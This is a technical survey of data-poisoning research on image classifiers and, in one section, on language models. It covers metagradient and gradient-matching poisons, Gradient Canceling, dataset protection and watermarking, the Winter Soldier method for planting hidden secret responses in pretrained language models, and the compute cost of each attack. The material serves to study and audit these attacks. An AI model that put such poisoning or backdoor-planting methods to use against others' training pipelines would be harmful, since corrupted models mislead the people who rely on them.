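For each parameter, the product of signs is 1 if the second move continues in the direction of the first, and $-1$ if it turns back. Parameters that end up further from their starting value count for more. If one parameter rises by 3 and then by 2, and another rises by 1 and then falls by 2, the score is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. A score of 1 means that every parameter keeps moving the same way. If the tiny change in the data sent the three runs to unrelated places, the score would average 0. (Each parameter's middle value would then come from the middle run a third of the time, and those cases would carry twice the average weight of the others.)

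They used this score to compare versions of the training program for ResNet-9, a small network, on CIFAR-10. It helped to widen the layers, to move batch normalization (which rescales a layer's values across each batch) before the activation function, and to divide the network's final outputs by about ten. For the poisoning experiment, they replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and the score strongly predicted how far an attacker could raise the validation loss by following the hypergradient.

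The attacker can't make the victim use the metasmooth training program. That program is therefore a kind of surrogate, and the poisons have to transfer from it to an ordinary training program.

### A thousand poisons on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues split the dataset's 60,000 images into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The victim trains for 12 epochs (an appendix table lists 18) and reaches 92.4% accuracy on clean data. The attacker controls 1,000 (2.5%) of the training examples. At each iteration, the program trains a new model from random weights on reshuffled data that include the current poisons, then measures the model's loss on a batch of validation images. It moves the poisons' pixels and labels a small step in the direction that raises this loss and clips them to valid values. A label can become a mixture of classes, such as part cat and part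 truck.

Each hypergradient is exact for only one random seed, but the seed changes at every iteration, so over many iterations the attacker lowers the victim's expected performance across training runs. MetaPoison approximates the same average with an ensemble of surrogates.

The poisons reduced test accuracy by 14 points to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean CIFAR-10. That is an unusually large drop for poisons in 2.5% of the data, because earlier attacks on deep networks had difficulty lowering accuracy by more than the share of data they altered. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poisons into an ordinary, non-metasmooth training program, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack kept more than two-thirds of its effect, although the ordinary program still trained a version of the same network on the same kind of data.

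### Gradient Canceling

The attack they compared against reduced accuracy by less than one point under the same rules. This was Gradient Canceling, from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. It avoids differentiating through training by choosing the end of the training run first. The attacker takes a cleanly trained model and changes its parameters directly, within a limit, until it performs badly. The attacker then looks for poisons that make these bad parameters, $w^*$, a place where training could stop:

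$$\min_{\text{poisons}}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,g_{\text{clean}}(w^*) + r\,g_{\text{poison}}(w^*)\,\big\|^2 .$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average training gradients on the clean data and the poisons, and $r$ is the number of poisons per clean example. If the sum is zero, gradient descent stays at $w^*$. Like Witches' Brew, the attack matches a gradient at one fixed set of parameters, but it has to match the gradient's length as well as its direction.

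The length makes small budgets difficult. Suppose a model's only parameter is the mean of its data, the clean data average 0, and the attacker wants the parameter to be 1. With 3 poisons per 100 clean points, each poison has to be at about 34. If no data point may exceed 10, 3 poisons can move the parameter only to about 0.29.

For classifiers there can be a minimum budget even without any limit on the poisons. In logistic regression, let $t$ be the score that $w^*$ gives an example, counted as positive if the classification is correct. The component of the example's gradient along $w^*$ is then proportional to

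$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} .$$

This is positive for a misclassified clean example and grows as the mistake gets worse. For a poison it can be negative, but never lower than about $-0.28$, because an example the model classifies with great confidence has almost no gradient. If $w^*$ gives every clean example a score of $-1$, each contributes 0.73, and the attacker needs at least 2.6 poisons per clean example. With scores of $-0.1$, the minimum falls to 0.19. Lu and colleagues prove that below this threshold no set of poisons, whatever their pixels and labels, can make $w^*$ the result of training. Regression with a squared loss has no such threshold, because a single extreme point can have an arbitrarily large gradient.

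The theorem covers one chosen set of parameters, $w^*$, and an attack can do a lot of damage without reaching them. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues estimated that the attacker would need 1.29 poisons per clean image to make the gradient zero at $w^*$. With only 0.03, they reduced accuracy by 13.73 points, compared with 21.69 for $w^*$ itself. Gradient matching, adapted to the same goal, reduced it by 6.01 points. Even a zero gradient at $w^*$ doesn't guarantee success, because a victim who starts from random weights may not end up there.

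The 13.73 points are hard to reconcile with the loss of less than one point that Engstrom and colleagues measured at a similar budget. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that poisons be valid images, which Lu and colleagues did not impose in their main results. Clipping poisons to valid pixel values does weaken the attack. On MNIST, with 0.03 poisons per clean image, it reduced the accuracy loss from 22.79 to 11.28 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 for a convolutional network. These are reductions of about half and two-fifths, but clipping would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the loss on CIFAR-10 to explain the difference. The two CIFAR-10 experiments also used different networks and training programs, and neither paper reports a CIFAR-10 run that changes only the clipping. The tenfold advantage of metagradients may therefore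 depend partly on the setup.

Gradient Canceling changes only the images and keeps their original labels, so Lu and colleagues describe it as clean-label. But it doesn't require the perturbations to be small, so nothing ensures that the labels still look correct to a person.

### Images made from malicious gradients

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gave the attacker much more access. Bouaziz and colleagues started from attacks on distributed training, where many machines each send a gradient and a malicious one can send anything. They asked whether a poisoner, who can supply only training examples, can produce equally harmful gradients.

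To find out, they repurposed gradient inversion, the technique for reconstructing private images from shared gradients that also led to Witches' Brew. In those two uses, the attacker imitates the gradient of a real image. But a malicious gradient may not come from any image, because an image has far fewer pixel values than a typical network has parameters, which means that most gradients don't correspond to an image.

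At every training step, the attacker sees the current weights, computes a malicious gradient with the help of some similar data, and optimizes new poisons to imitate it. Three kinds of malicious gradient gave very different results:

- A gradient that reverses the victim's update only slightly slowed training when 1% of each batch was poisoned.
- A gradient that makes the update perpendicular to the useful direction did no better.
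- The third kind starts from the average clean gradient and shifts every entry by a multiple of that entry's standard deviation. At the same 1%, training with plain stochastic gradient descent collapsed in three of four runs, leaving the small convolutional network at chance level.

Bouaziz and colleagues present this as the first time that a minority of poisoned data made a neural network useless. The result depends heavily on the optimizer. The same network never collapsed when trained with Adam, which rescales each update. Even with 20% of the batch poisoned, its best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%, although it took up to 34 epochs to reach that best accuracy instead of 4. The attack also became weaker when the poisons had to stay close to real images, the restriction that matters for a clean-label attack. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model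 impractical for now, since few attackers can read a victim's weights and insert new images at every step.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, removed that continuous access. They target a weakness of ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for every negative input. A neuron whose input is always negative passes back no gradient through its activation and may never recover. The attacker puts a local copy of the network into a state meant to silence many neurons, by choosing a harmful order for the training examples or by rearranging the weights. The attacker then computes that copy's gradient for one digit class and uses gradient inversion to synthesize images with a similar gradient. The victim starts from separate random weights and shuffles the poisons in with the rest of the data.

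They tested this on MNIST with a small fully connected network. In most cases, adding 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 real ones left accuracy at about 86% to 88% after five epochs, compared with 96% for a clean model. Each case is a single run with one seed, and some of the models recovered within the five epochs.

Silenced neurons probably do not explain these losses. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a model that failed on one digit and still recognized the other nine would lose roughly the same eight to ten points. When Li and colleagues added 200 poisons for each of the ten digits, 2,000 in all, the model recovered to nearly clean accuracy. They did not report accuracy for each digit or the number of inactive neurons, and they did not test 200 random images with the same label. The experiment therefore shows that the added images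 can slow or damage training, but not that they do so by silencing neurons.

### Using exact hypergradients for clean-label attacks

Turning metagradient descent into a targeted clean-label attack would require little new mathematics. The attacker would replace the validation loss with the adversarial loss on the target image, leave the labels unchanged, and project the pixels back to within $\varepsilon$ of their original values after every step. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an attack.

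The accuracy experiment gives little idea of how well a clean-label version would work. Engstrom and colleagues did not test how much of the 14-point loss came from altering the images rather than the labels, which a clean-label attacker can't change. They argue that lowering accuracy on unseen data is harder than changing the prediction for one known image. That may be true under equal constraints, but their attacker could alter each example far more than a bound of 8 or 16 would allow.

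A defensive use of the same method gives better evidence about transfer. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to test training algorithms that promise differential privacy, a limit on how much any one example can affect the model. The auditor adds a random half of a set of images, called canaries, to the training data, then uses the finished model to guess which ones were added. More accurate guesses mean the model must be leaking more about its training data. Boglioni and colleagues optimized 1,000 canaries so that a model would have a low loss on those it trained on and a high loss on the rest.

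They computed the hypergradients on a ResNet-9 with ordinary training, using a new random initialization and data order each time. The canaries still worked on a larger network with a different architecture, trained with a private algorithm that clips every example's gradient and adds noise. On CIFAR-10, with a guaranteed privacy parameter of 8, the audit proved a leak of at least 0.73 with optimized canaries, 0.41 with random training images and 0.23 with mislabelled ones. The advantage was inconsistent at the strictest privacy setting. Data optimized through one training run can evidently keep its effect under a very different one, though a poison has to change the prediction for another image, while a canary only has to be memorable.

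Even for canaries, an exact hypergradient was not always worth the extra computation. Boglioni and colleagues also tried a simpler method that optimizes each image to have the largest possible gradient on a surrogate. Its canaries beat the metagradient ones on CIFAR-10, matched them on CIFAR-100 and did worse on two datasets of small greyscale images. An exact hypergradient may also not be worth the computation for clean-label attacks at $\varepsilon = 16$, where gradient matching already succeeds on most targets. It has more room to improve results at $\varepsilon = 8$, where gradient matching usually fails.

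## Gradient matching used to protect or mark a dataset

A dataset's owner can apply gradient matching to the images before releasing them. Geiping and colleagues suggested in 2020 that people could poison the photographs they share so that automated systems can't learn from them. Later work uses the owner's full access to the data to make a released dataset useless for training, or to show afterwards that somebody trained on it.

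### Making a released dataset useless for training

*Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) considers a social media company that displays its users' photographs but doesn't want competitors to train on them. Before release, the company perturbs every image by at most $\varepsilon$, leaving the labels unchanged, to make a model trained on the released images do badly on new ones.

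The method keeps the cosine objective of Witches' Brew and changes the gradient to be matched. With $S$ for the clean dataset and $S+\Delta$ for the perturbed one, the company minimizes

$$\mathcal{A}(\Delta,\theta) = 1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}'(S),\;\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(S+\Delta)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}' = -\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a surrogate trained on clean data gives an image's correct label. MetaPoison used the same loss $\mathcal{L}'$ for self-concealment. It is low when the model is sure that the correct label is wrong.

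For a single image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}' = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

The gradient to imitate is therefore the image's own training gradient, reversed and rescaled. The rescaling compensates for the small gradients of images that the surrogate classifies confidently. At $p=0.99$ the factor is 99. Without rescaling, the few images that the surrogate still gets wrong would dominate the sum.

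The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks for both surrogate and victim, and trained the victim from scratch. The table compares the method with random noise and with TensorClog, an earlier method designed to make training gradients vanish.

| Training data | $\varepsilon$ | Victim's accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | – | 93.16% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 8 | 90.52% |
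| CIFAR-10, TensorClog | 8 | 84.24% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 8 | 36.83% |
| ImageNet, clean | – | 65.70% |
| ImageNet, gradient matching | 8 | 37.58% |
| ImageNet, gradient matching | 16 | 27.49% |

The 36.83% accuracy is the most favourable of several CIFAR-10 results. For the same network and bound, accuracy was 44.82% in another set of runs and 55.34% when Fowl and colleagues used an independent training program.

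Witches' Brew had trouble with four target images because their gradients pointed in different directions. Here the gradients of the perturbed images have to match only one average direction, and the victim's training set contains no clean images to counteract them. The result shows that gradient matching can change a model's behaviour on a whole distribution of images, at least when the owner controls all the training data.

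Face recognition was harder to disrupt. The victim trains a feature extractor on one set of people, then identifies new people by comparing their photographs with clean reference photographs. The company can damage the extractor but can't alter the reference photographs. On a dataset of celebrity faces, identification accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.5% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and to 61.5% at $\varepsilon = 16$. Fowl and colleagues argue that even a few points can matter commercially, but after a drop that small the system would still identify most people.

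### Perturbing images one at a time

A company that receives uploads continuously can't wait for the whole dataset before modifying the images. Fowl and colleagues therefore treated the denominator of the cosine as a constant. This reduces the objective to a sum of inner products, one for each image, so the company can optimize each image without knowing the others. They also used only part of the data to train the surrogate and estimate the gradient to be matched. The table gives the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

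| Share of the data used | Images optimized together | Images optimized separately |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46.66% | not reported |
| 10% | 44.09% | 36.42% |
| 5% | 74.64% | 59.59% |

These figures have no error bars, but they suggest that the perturbations don't need to be coordinated. This is a little surprising, because an inner product also increases with gradient length, which the cosine in Witches' Brew excludes by design. The surrogate can also be quite poor, since one trained on a tenth of the data gave a good enough direction to do as much damage as one trained on all of it.

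### Why nearly all the data must be altered

The protection depends on the victim having little clean data. Fowl later tested partial protection using a successor method, which perturbs images so that an already trained model misclassifies them. Models trained on a mixture of protected and clean images did about as well as models trained on the clean images alone.

That experiment did not use gradient matching, but gradient matching also did little damage when Lu and colleagues mixed only a few poisons into many clean images. A competitor with another source of photographs therefore loses little beyond the use of the protected ones. The owner also can do nothing about copies that others collected before the protection began.

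### Marking a dataset with secret keys

An owner who is happy for others to use the data may still want to know who did. Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi (2025), in *Data Taggants*, alter a small part of an image dataset so that models trained on it respond in a particular way to inputs only the owner knows. (Taggants are markers that manufacturers add to materials to make them traceable.) The procedure is as follows:

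1. Generate several key images by choosing every pixel value at random, and give each a label drawn at random from all the classes.
2. For each key, choose a group of ordinary images whose correct label is the key's label.
3. Perturb each group within $\varepsilon = 16$ until its training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the key with its label. An extra term in the objective penalizes changes that a person would notice.
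4. Release the dataset and keep the keys secret.

In the ImageNet experiments, the owner altered 0.1% of the training set and used ten keys. Each key therefore had about 128 altered images, a tenth of the number in an average class.

When Witches' Brew has several targets, it matches their average gradient. Splitting the images into separate groups instead gives each key some images whose gradients match that key's gradient alone.

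### Testing a suspect model

To test a model, the owner shows it the keys and counts how often a key's label is among the model's ten most likely classes. The owner doesn't need access to the model's weights or exact probabilities. Because the owner drew the labels at random from 1,000 classes, a model that never saw the altered dataset has a 1% chance of including a given key's label in its top ten.

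With $K$ keys and $m$ hits, the probability that such a model does at least this well is

$$P(Z\ge m)=\sum_{z=m}^{K}\binom{K}{z}\,0.01^{z}\;0.99^{K-z}.$$

For ten keys, the chance of no hits is $0.99^{10} = 90.4\%$, and the chance of exactly one is $10 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{9} = 9.1\%$, which leaves 0.43% for two or more. An owner who accuses anyone whose model gets at least two hits will wrongly accuse about one in 230 innocent developers, which matches the 0.4% false-positive rate that Bouaziz and colleagues state. However, their written rule requires an accuracy of "at least" 10%, which would count a single hit and raise the rate to 9.6%.

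The calculation does not depend on how an innocent model classifies random images. Even if the model assigns them all to the same class, it still has a 1% chance on each because the labels are random. Earlier watermarking methods assumed that an innocent model's predictions would barely change when the owner added a trigger, which an accused developer could dispute.

The experiments weaken the guarantee slightly because the owner made 20 keys and kept the ten with the best gradient alignment on the surrogate. An innocent model trained on similar data may resemble the surrogate, so the kept labels may not be independent of that model's predictions. Counting all 20 keys gives a safe bound, since the ten kept can't contain more hits than the full set. With 20 keys, the chance of two or more hits is 1.7%. The selection hardly matters for a model that gets eight or nine hits. An accused developer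 could also fairly ask for proof that the owner fixed the keys before seeing the model.

### What the marked models learned

The main test used DeiT-small, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, as both the surrogate and the victim. The table compares ways of planting the keys with 0.1% of ImageNet.

| Method | Key's label is the first choice | Key's label is in the top ten |
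|---|---|---|
| Putting the keys themselves in the dataset | 85% | 100% |
| Blending the keys into ordinary images at 20% opacity | 10% | 55% |
| Gradient matching, random keys | 10% | 87.5% |
| Gradient matching, test photographs as keys | 0% | 27.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary images was 64.2%, the same as for clean models. By the attack papers' standard, which counts only a model's top prediction, gradient matching succeeded on one key in ten. The other keys rose far up the ranking without reaching the top, which would be a failure for an attacker but is enough for a statistical test.

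Across four separately trained models, Bouaziz and colleagues report a combined probability of $10^{-59.6}$ that models not trained on the dataset would do as well. A dataset owner usually has only one suspect model. If that model gets nine hits out of ten, the probability is about $10^{-17}$, which is still overwhelming evidence.

Random images were much easier to plant than photographs. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) report in the preprint of the same paper that the gap grew when the victim trained for 800 epochs instead of 100. After 800 epochs, the planted label was among the victim's top ten predictions for 85% of random keys and for none of the photographs. This is probably because the clean data contains nothing that resembles random pixels, whereas it contains many pictures of dogs, whose gradients push the model towards classifying a photograph of a dog correctly. The attack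 papers used only photographs as targets, so they could not show how much of the difficulty comes from this effect. Each photograph here also had far fewer poisons than the targets in most of the ImageNet attacks by Geiping and colleagues.

The method fails when very little of the dataset is altered. At 0.01%, only 5% of the random keys had their label in the top ten predictions. The guarantee covers only false accusations, so a developer can train on the dataset and go undetected. When the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the victim was a DeiT network with different augmentation, the victim recognized about one key in ten, too few to prove that it was trained on the dataset.

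*Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts the approach from images to audio, altering 1% of a dataset.

### Secret sequences in language models

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) use gradient matching to plant a secret in a language model during pretraining, when the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a huge collection of text. The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens followed by a response of one to ten random tokens. The dataset's owner adds other sequences whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the secret response given its prompt. The secret itself never appears in the training data.

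Pixel values can change by small amounts, but tokens can't. There is nothing a third of the way from "cat" to "truck", so the owner has no gradient to follow from one token to another. Bouaziz and colleagues get around this with a continuous relaxation called Gumbel-Softmax. Each position $i$ in a poison has a vector $\Psi_i$ with one adjustable score per token in the vocabulary, and the method turns the scores into weights:

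$$\pi_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Psi_i+G_i}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $G_i$ is random noise that makes the weights behave like a random draw of one token, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to selecting just one. The surrogate receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the owner can backpropagate the cosine objective to $\Psi_i$. After 200 updates, the owner draws tokens from the optimized distributions and inserts the resulting text into the dataset. The alignment achieved with averaged embeddings may not carry over fully to the drawn tokens, so the method must be tested on trained models.

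Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. They used 5 billion tokens of text for each of the two smaller models and 10 billion for the largest. In the main experiments, poisons made up 0.003% of the tokens, or about 150,000 in 5 billion. The method still worked on one secret when poisons made up 0.001% of the tokens.

The test works as it does for images. The owner gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether the first token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions, then adds the correct token and repeats the check for the next one. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that was not trained on the dataset has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of passing each check. Four hits out of four would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-14}$, close to the best result for the 360-million-parameter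 model with four one-token secrets. For the largest model with four five-token secrets, the reported probability was $1.09\times10^{-55}$, which would correspond to about 17 hits out of 20.

Larger models learned the secrets better. With five-token responses, the smallest model ranked the correct token in its top 20 at 20% of positions, the middle one at 80% and the largest at 100%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change significantly.

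A comparison method tests whether the poisons work only by linking prompt words to response words. It places every pair of prompt and response tokens at their proper positions in otherwise random text. On the 360-million-parameter model, its best result had a probability of only about $10^{-4}$, so matching the gradient teaches the model more than these pairings do. Inserting the secret itself worked better than either method, but a developer can block a model from repeating its training text.

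These experiments also test gradient matching with far less repetition than the image attacks. A MetaPoison victim trains on each poison 200 times, while the language models probably trained on each one only a few times.

The text poisons have no equivalent of the bound $\varepsilon$ because they are new sequences, not slightly altered documents. They read as strings of unrelated words. For the first version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran a standard text-quality classifier on them, and it marked every one as low quality. Gradient matching can plant a secret in a language model, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so with text a reader would accept as ordinary.

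## What each construction costs to compute

The compute these attacks require is hard to compare across papers because some report passes through a network, others report epochs or GPU-hours, and several give no figure. The papers usually describe their settings in enough detail to estimate the missing figures.

A convenient unit of compute is the pass, which takes one image forward through a network and its gradient back, as in ordinary training. An epoch on CIFAR-10 is 50,000 passes. Attacks that differentiate through a training gradient need second derivatives, so Huang and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues both count each unrolled step in MetaPoison twice. That may be slightly low, because Engstrom and colleagues put backpropagation through a gradient at two to three times the work of ordinary backpropagation. If ordinary backpropagation is two-thirds of a pass, each such step should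 count as 2.3 to 3 passes.

An epoch takes longer on a larger network such as ResNet-18 than on MetaPoison's six-layer network, so the epoch counts below compare the amount of training in each attack, not its running time.

### Two counts for MetaPoison

Huang and colleagues count the passes that each poison makes while the attacker optimizes it:

$$2 \text{ unrolled steps} \times 2 \text{ for backpropagation} \times 60 \text{ updates} \times 24 \text{ surrogates} = 5{,}760.$$

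They compare their 5,760 passes per poison with the 12,000 that Shafahi and colleagues reported for feature collision, and conclude that the two attacks need about the same amount of computation once the surrogates have been trained. At 5,760 passes each, 500 poisons would take 2.9 million passes, or 58 epochs.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues arrive at a much larger figure for the same attack:

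$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 + 253 = 8{,}893 \text{ epochs}.$$

The gap arises because Geiping and colleagues also count the clean images. MetaPoison places its poisons in ordinary training batches, so at a budget of 1% each poison comes with about 99 clean images. Each surrogate therefore processes the whole dataset for every update, and 5,760 passes per image amount to 5,760 epochs. Geiping and colleagues also count a third step, the ordinary epoch of training that each surrogate receives after every update, which adds 2,880 epochs. The remaining 253 epochs are for training the surrogates beforehand.

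The larger count contains two small errors. It sums the surrogates' starting epochs only up to 22, which gives 253, but they run from 0 to 23 and add up to 276. It also doubles the ordinary training epoch, although the attacker never backpropagates through it. Correcting both gives 5,760 + 1,440 + 276 = 7,476 epochs.

A feature-collision attack needs no clean images in its batches, so its 12,000 passes per poison are nearly all of its computation. For 500 poisons, they come to 120 epochs, a small fraction of MetaPoison's total. The comparison by Huang and colleagues therefore greatly understates how much computation MetaPoison needs.

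MetaPoison took about 6 GPU-hours to make 500 poisons for CIFAR-10, or 5 with surrogates loaded from saved checkpoints. These times suggest that even the estimate of 7,476 epochs is too high. If loading checkpoints saves an hour, the 276 epochs of preparation took about 13 seconds each. At that speed, the other five hours would cover only about 1,400 epochs, not 7,200. This is weak evidence, because the times are rounded and the preparation may include start-up work or idle GPUs. The program may also skip some of the work in the formula. With 500 poisons, about 28% of the 125-image batches contain none and don't need unrolling.

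Most of the computation is on clean images, so optimizing more poisons adds little. Optimizing 5,000 poisons instead of 500 would put a poison in practically every batch and increase the number of unrolled steps by at most 40%. Optimizing a whole class and using only part of it, as Huang and colleagues did in their main experiments, therefore takes less computation than it sounds.

The number of surrogates is harder to reduce. In an ablation, poisons made with one surrogate were ineffective, and success rose as surrogates were added until it levelled off at around 24 surrogates. More updates also make the poisons stronger, but by Geiping and colleagues' formula, using 200 updates instead of 60 would take about 29,000 epochs.

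### What gradient matching leaves out

Witches' Brew removes the clean images, the unrolled steps and 23 of the 24 surrogates. Each update involves only the poisons and one fixed network. With 250 updates and eight restarts, each poison takes part in 2,000 updates, which count as 4,000 passes because of the second derivative. The cost in epochs depends only on the share $b$ of the dataset that the attacker poisons:

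$$2 \times 250 \times 8 \times b = 4{,}000\,b.$$

Optimizing the poisons takes the equivalent of 40 epochs of training at the usual budget of 1% of CIFAR-10. Training the surrogate adds about 40 more, the length of a victim's training run in these experiments, so the whole attack takes about as much compute as training two ordinary models. Geiping and colleagues describe the optimization as taking about as long as one epoch of training. That fits small budgets, but at 1% a single restart takes five epochs.

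Restarts improve the poisons with little extra computation because they reuse the same surrogate. Training a second surrogate takes 40 epochs, and using it doubles the work of every update. On the benchmark with $\varepsilon = 8$, using four surrogates instead of one raised success against ResNet-18 from 45% to 55% but took roughly four times the computation.

On ImageNet, the attacker can download the surrogate, and the formula gives two epochs at a budget of 0.05% and four at 0.1%. Geiping and colleagues report that their attack took less than four GPU-hours on the Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. They calculated that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days on the same hardware, at least 3,000 times as much, but did not run it. The calculation uses the CIFAR-10 settings, and MetaPoison might need different ones to succeed on ImageNet.

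The two ImageNet figures are consistent. Dividing 500 GPU-days by 8,893 epochs gives 1.35 GPU-hours per epoch. At that rate, the two to four epochs of gradient matching would take 2.7 to 5.4 GPU-hours, close to the reported time.

Gradient matching still takes far less compute than MetaPoison if the MetaPoison epoch count is too high. With 7,476 epochs, the estimate for MetaPoison falls to about 420 GPU-days. If the CIFAR-10 timing is a better guide and the true figure is nearer 1,700 epochs, it falls to about 95 GPU-days, which is still more than 500 times the compute that gradient matching needs.

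### What retraining adds to Sleeper Agent

Sleeper Agent also requires computation on the clean images, because the attacker retrains the surrogate on the whole poisoned dataset. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate first trains for 40 epochs. If each of the four retraining rounds also takes 40 epochs, they add 160.

The steps other than retraining take little computation. To choose which images to poison, the attacker computes the gradients of all 5,000 images in the adversarial class, which takes a tenth of an epoch. The 250 updates to 500 poisons take five epochs if the attacker runs the optimization once. The attacker must also compute the gradient on triggered source images, which takes at most 25 epochs, when every update uses all 5,000 images of the source class. The total is between 205 and 230 epochs, and retraining accounts for at least 70% of it.

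Retraining takes an even larger share of the compute on ImageNet. At a budget of 0.05%, the updates should take less than one epoch, while two rounds of retraining at 40 epochs each would take about 108 GPU-hours at the speed implied by Geiping and colleagues' figures. Retraining doubled the success rate on ResNet-18.

### Shared triggers and whole training runs

Narcissus needs no second derivatives. Its largest computation is probably training the surrogate on public images, which the attacker does only once. Fine-tuning the surrogate for five epochs on 5,000 images of the adversarial class is equivalent to half a CIFAR-10 epoch. The computation for the 1,000 trigger updates depends on how many images each update uses. The updates would take the equivalent of 2.5 CIFAR-10 epochs with batches of 125, or 100 epochs if each one averaged over the whole class.

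Yang and colleagues' Checkerboard pattern requires no such computation. The attacker fills in alternating signs and adds the pattern to the chosen images, which takes 61,440 additions for 20 CIFAR-10 images. The older sinusoidal trigger, SIG, takes equally little computation.

At the other extreme, metagradient descent repeats whole training runs for every update to the poisons. The CIFAR-10 victim in Engstrom and colleagues' attack trains on 40,000 images for 12 epochs with batches of 250, which makes 1,920 steps. Splitting the run into 44 parts, and each part into single steps, requires three training runs and about 88 stored states. Differentiating through every step adds the equivalent of two more runs. One hypergradient therefore takes five runs of 480,000 passes each, which equals 48 standard CIFAR-10 epochs, or 72 if the victim trains for the 18 epochs listed in the paper's appendix.

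Engstrom and colleagues give no GPU time for the attack, so its total compute has to be estimated from the number of updates. Fifty updates, the number they used to tune a learning-rate schedule, would take 2,400 epochs. About 155 updates would take as many epochs as the corrected count for MetaPoison. These figures are low because the training run is short. If the victim trained for 200 epochs, as MetaPoison's victims do, a single hypergradient would take around 1,000 epochs on the full training set.

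The table separates times reported for actual runs from compute calculated from the settings. Epochs are CIFAR-10 epochs except in the ImageNet rows, and the dates are the papers' dates.

| Attack and task | Reported time | Calculated cost | Hardware and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison, 500 CIFAR-10 poisons | about 6 GPU-hours | 7,476 epochs (8,893 as published) | GPU model not given with the time, 2020 |
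| MetaPoison, ImageNet | not run | over 500 GPU-days | RTX 2080 Ti, 2020 |
| Witches' Brew, 500 CIFAR-10 poisons | – | 80 epochs, including the surrogate | epoch count only, 2020 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | under 4 GPU-hours | 2 to 4 epochs, with a downloaded surrogate | RTX 2080 Ti, 2020 |
| Sleeper Agent, 500 CIFAR-10 poisons | – | 205 to 230 epochs | epoch count only, 2021 |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 trigger | – | 3 to 100 epochs, plus training the surrogate | epoch count only, 2022 |
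| Metagradient descent, 1,000 CIFAR-10 poisons | – | 48 to 72 epochs per update | epoch count only, 2025 |
| Checkerboard, 20 CIFAR-10 poisons | – | no training or optimization | any computer, 2026 |

### Faster hardware and larger datasets

A faster GPU shortens each pass but does not change the number of passes. On hardware ten times as fast as the RTX 2080 Ti, MetaPoison would take 50 GPU-days instead of 500. Eight of these faster GPUs could finish in about a week if the work divided evenly, which is still a lot of computation but no longer impractical. Gradient matching would take less than half a GPU-hour on the same hardware.

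Attacks that use second derivatives may gain less from new hardware than ordinary training does. Engstrom and colleagues' program needs 32-bit arithmetic or a close variant, while much of the speed of recent GPUs comes from number formats with fewer bits. They also note that ordinary training benefits from specialized software, and that no equivalent exists yet for backpropagating through a gradient.

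Additional GPUs speed up work that can run in parallel, such as MetaPoison's 24 surrogates or the eight restarts of Witches' Brew. Successive updates must still run in order, because each starts from the result of the one before. This limits metagradient descent most, since each of its updates contains several complete training runs.

Each pass through a larger network takes more compute for every attack except Checkerboard, unless the attacker uses a smaller surrogate that matches the victim less well. MetaPoison and the retraining step in Sleeper Agent go through the whole dataset, so their compute grows in proportion to its size. The compute for gradient matching grows with the number of poisons, so it rises with the dataset if the attacker poisons a fixed percentage but stays the same if a fixed number is enough. Narcissus can keep the same public surrogate however much data the victim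 collects.

For researchers, testing an attack can take more compute than making the poisons. Geiping and colleagues trained 80 victims for each CIFAR-10 success rate. At 40 epochs per victim, that is 3,200 epochs, compared with about 440 to train one surrogate and make all ten sets of poisons. Training an ImageNet victim would take about 54 GPU-hours at the speed implied above, more than 13 times the GPU time reported for the attack, which helps explain why they trained only one per target. An attacker can skip these tests, but would then release the poisons without direct evidence that they work.

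## Transfer to unknown architectures and new training runs

An attacker who releases poisons without testing them relies on the victim's training to resemble their own. The victim always starts from a new random seed, which changes the initial weights and batch order, and may also use an architecture the attacker didn't expect. If the victim trains through a commercial service, the attacker may not know the optimizer, image size or training length either. Success rates are lower for unknown architectures than for new seeds, and the few tests on a commercial service are too small to give a reliable rate.

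### Why poisons can work on other networks

Gradient matching aligns the poisons' gradient with the target's gradient at one set of weights. A victim trained from another seed ends up with weights that look unrelated, but it may have learned the same filters as the network used to craft the poisons, in a different order. Reordering the filters reorders the entries of both gradients in the same way, so the cosine between them stays the same. In practice the filters also differ, which weakens the alignment.

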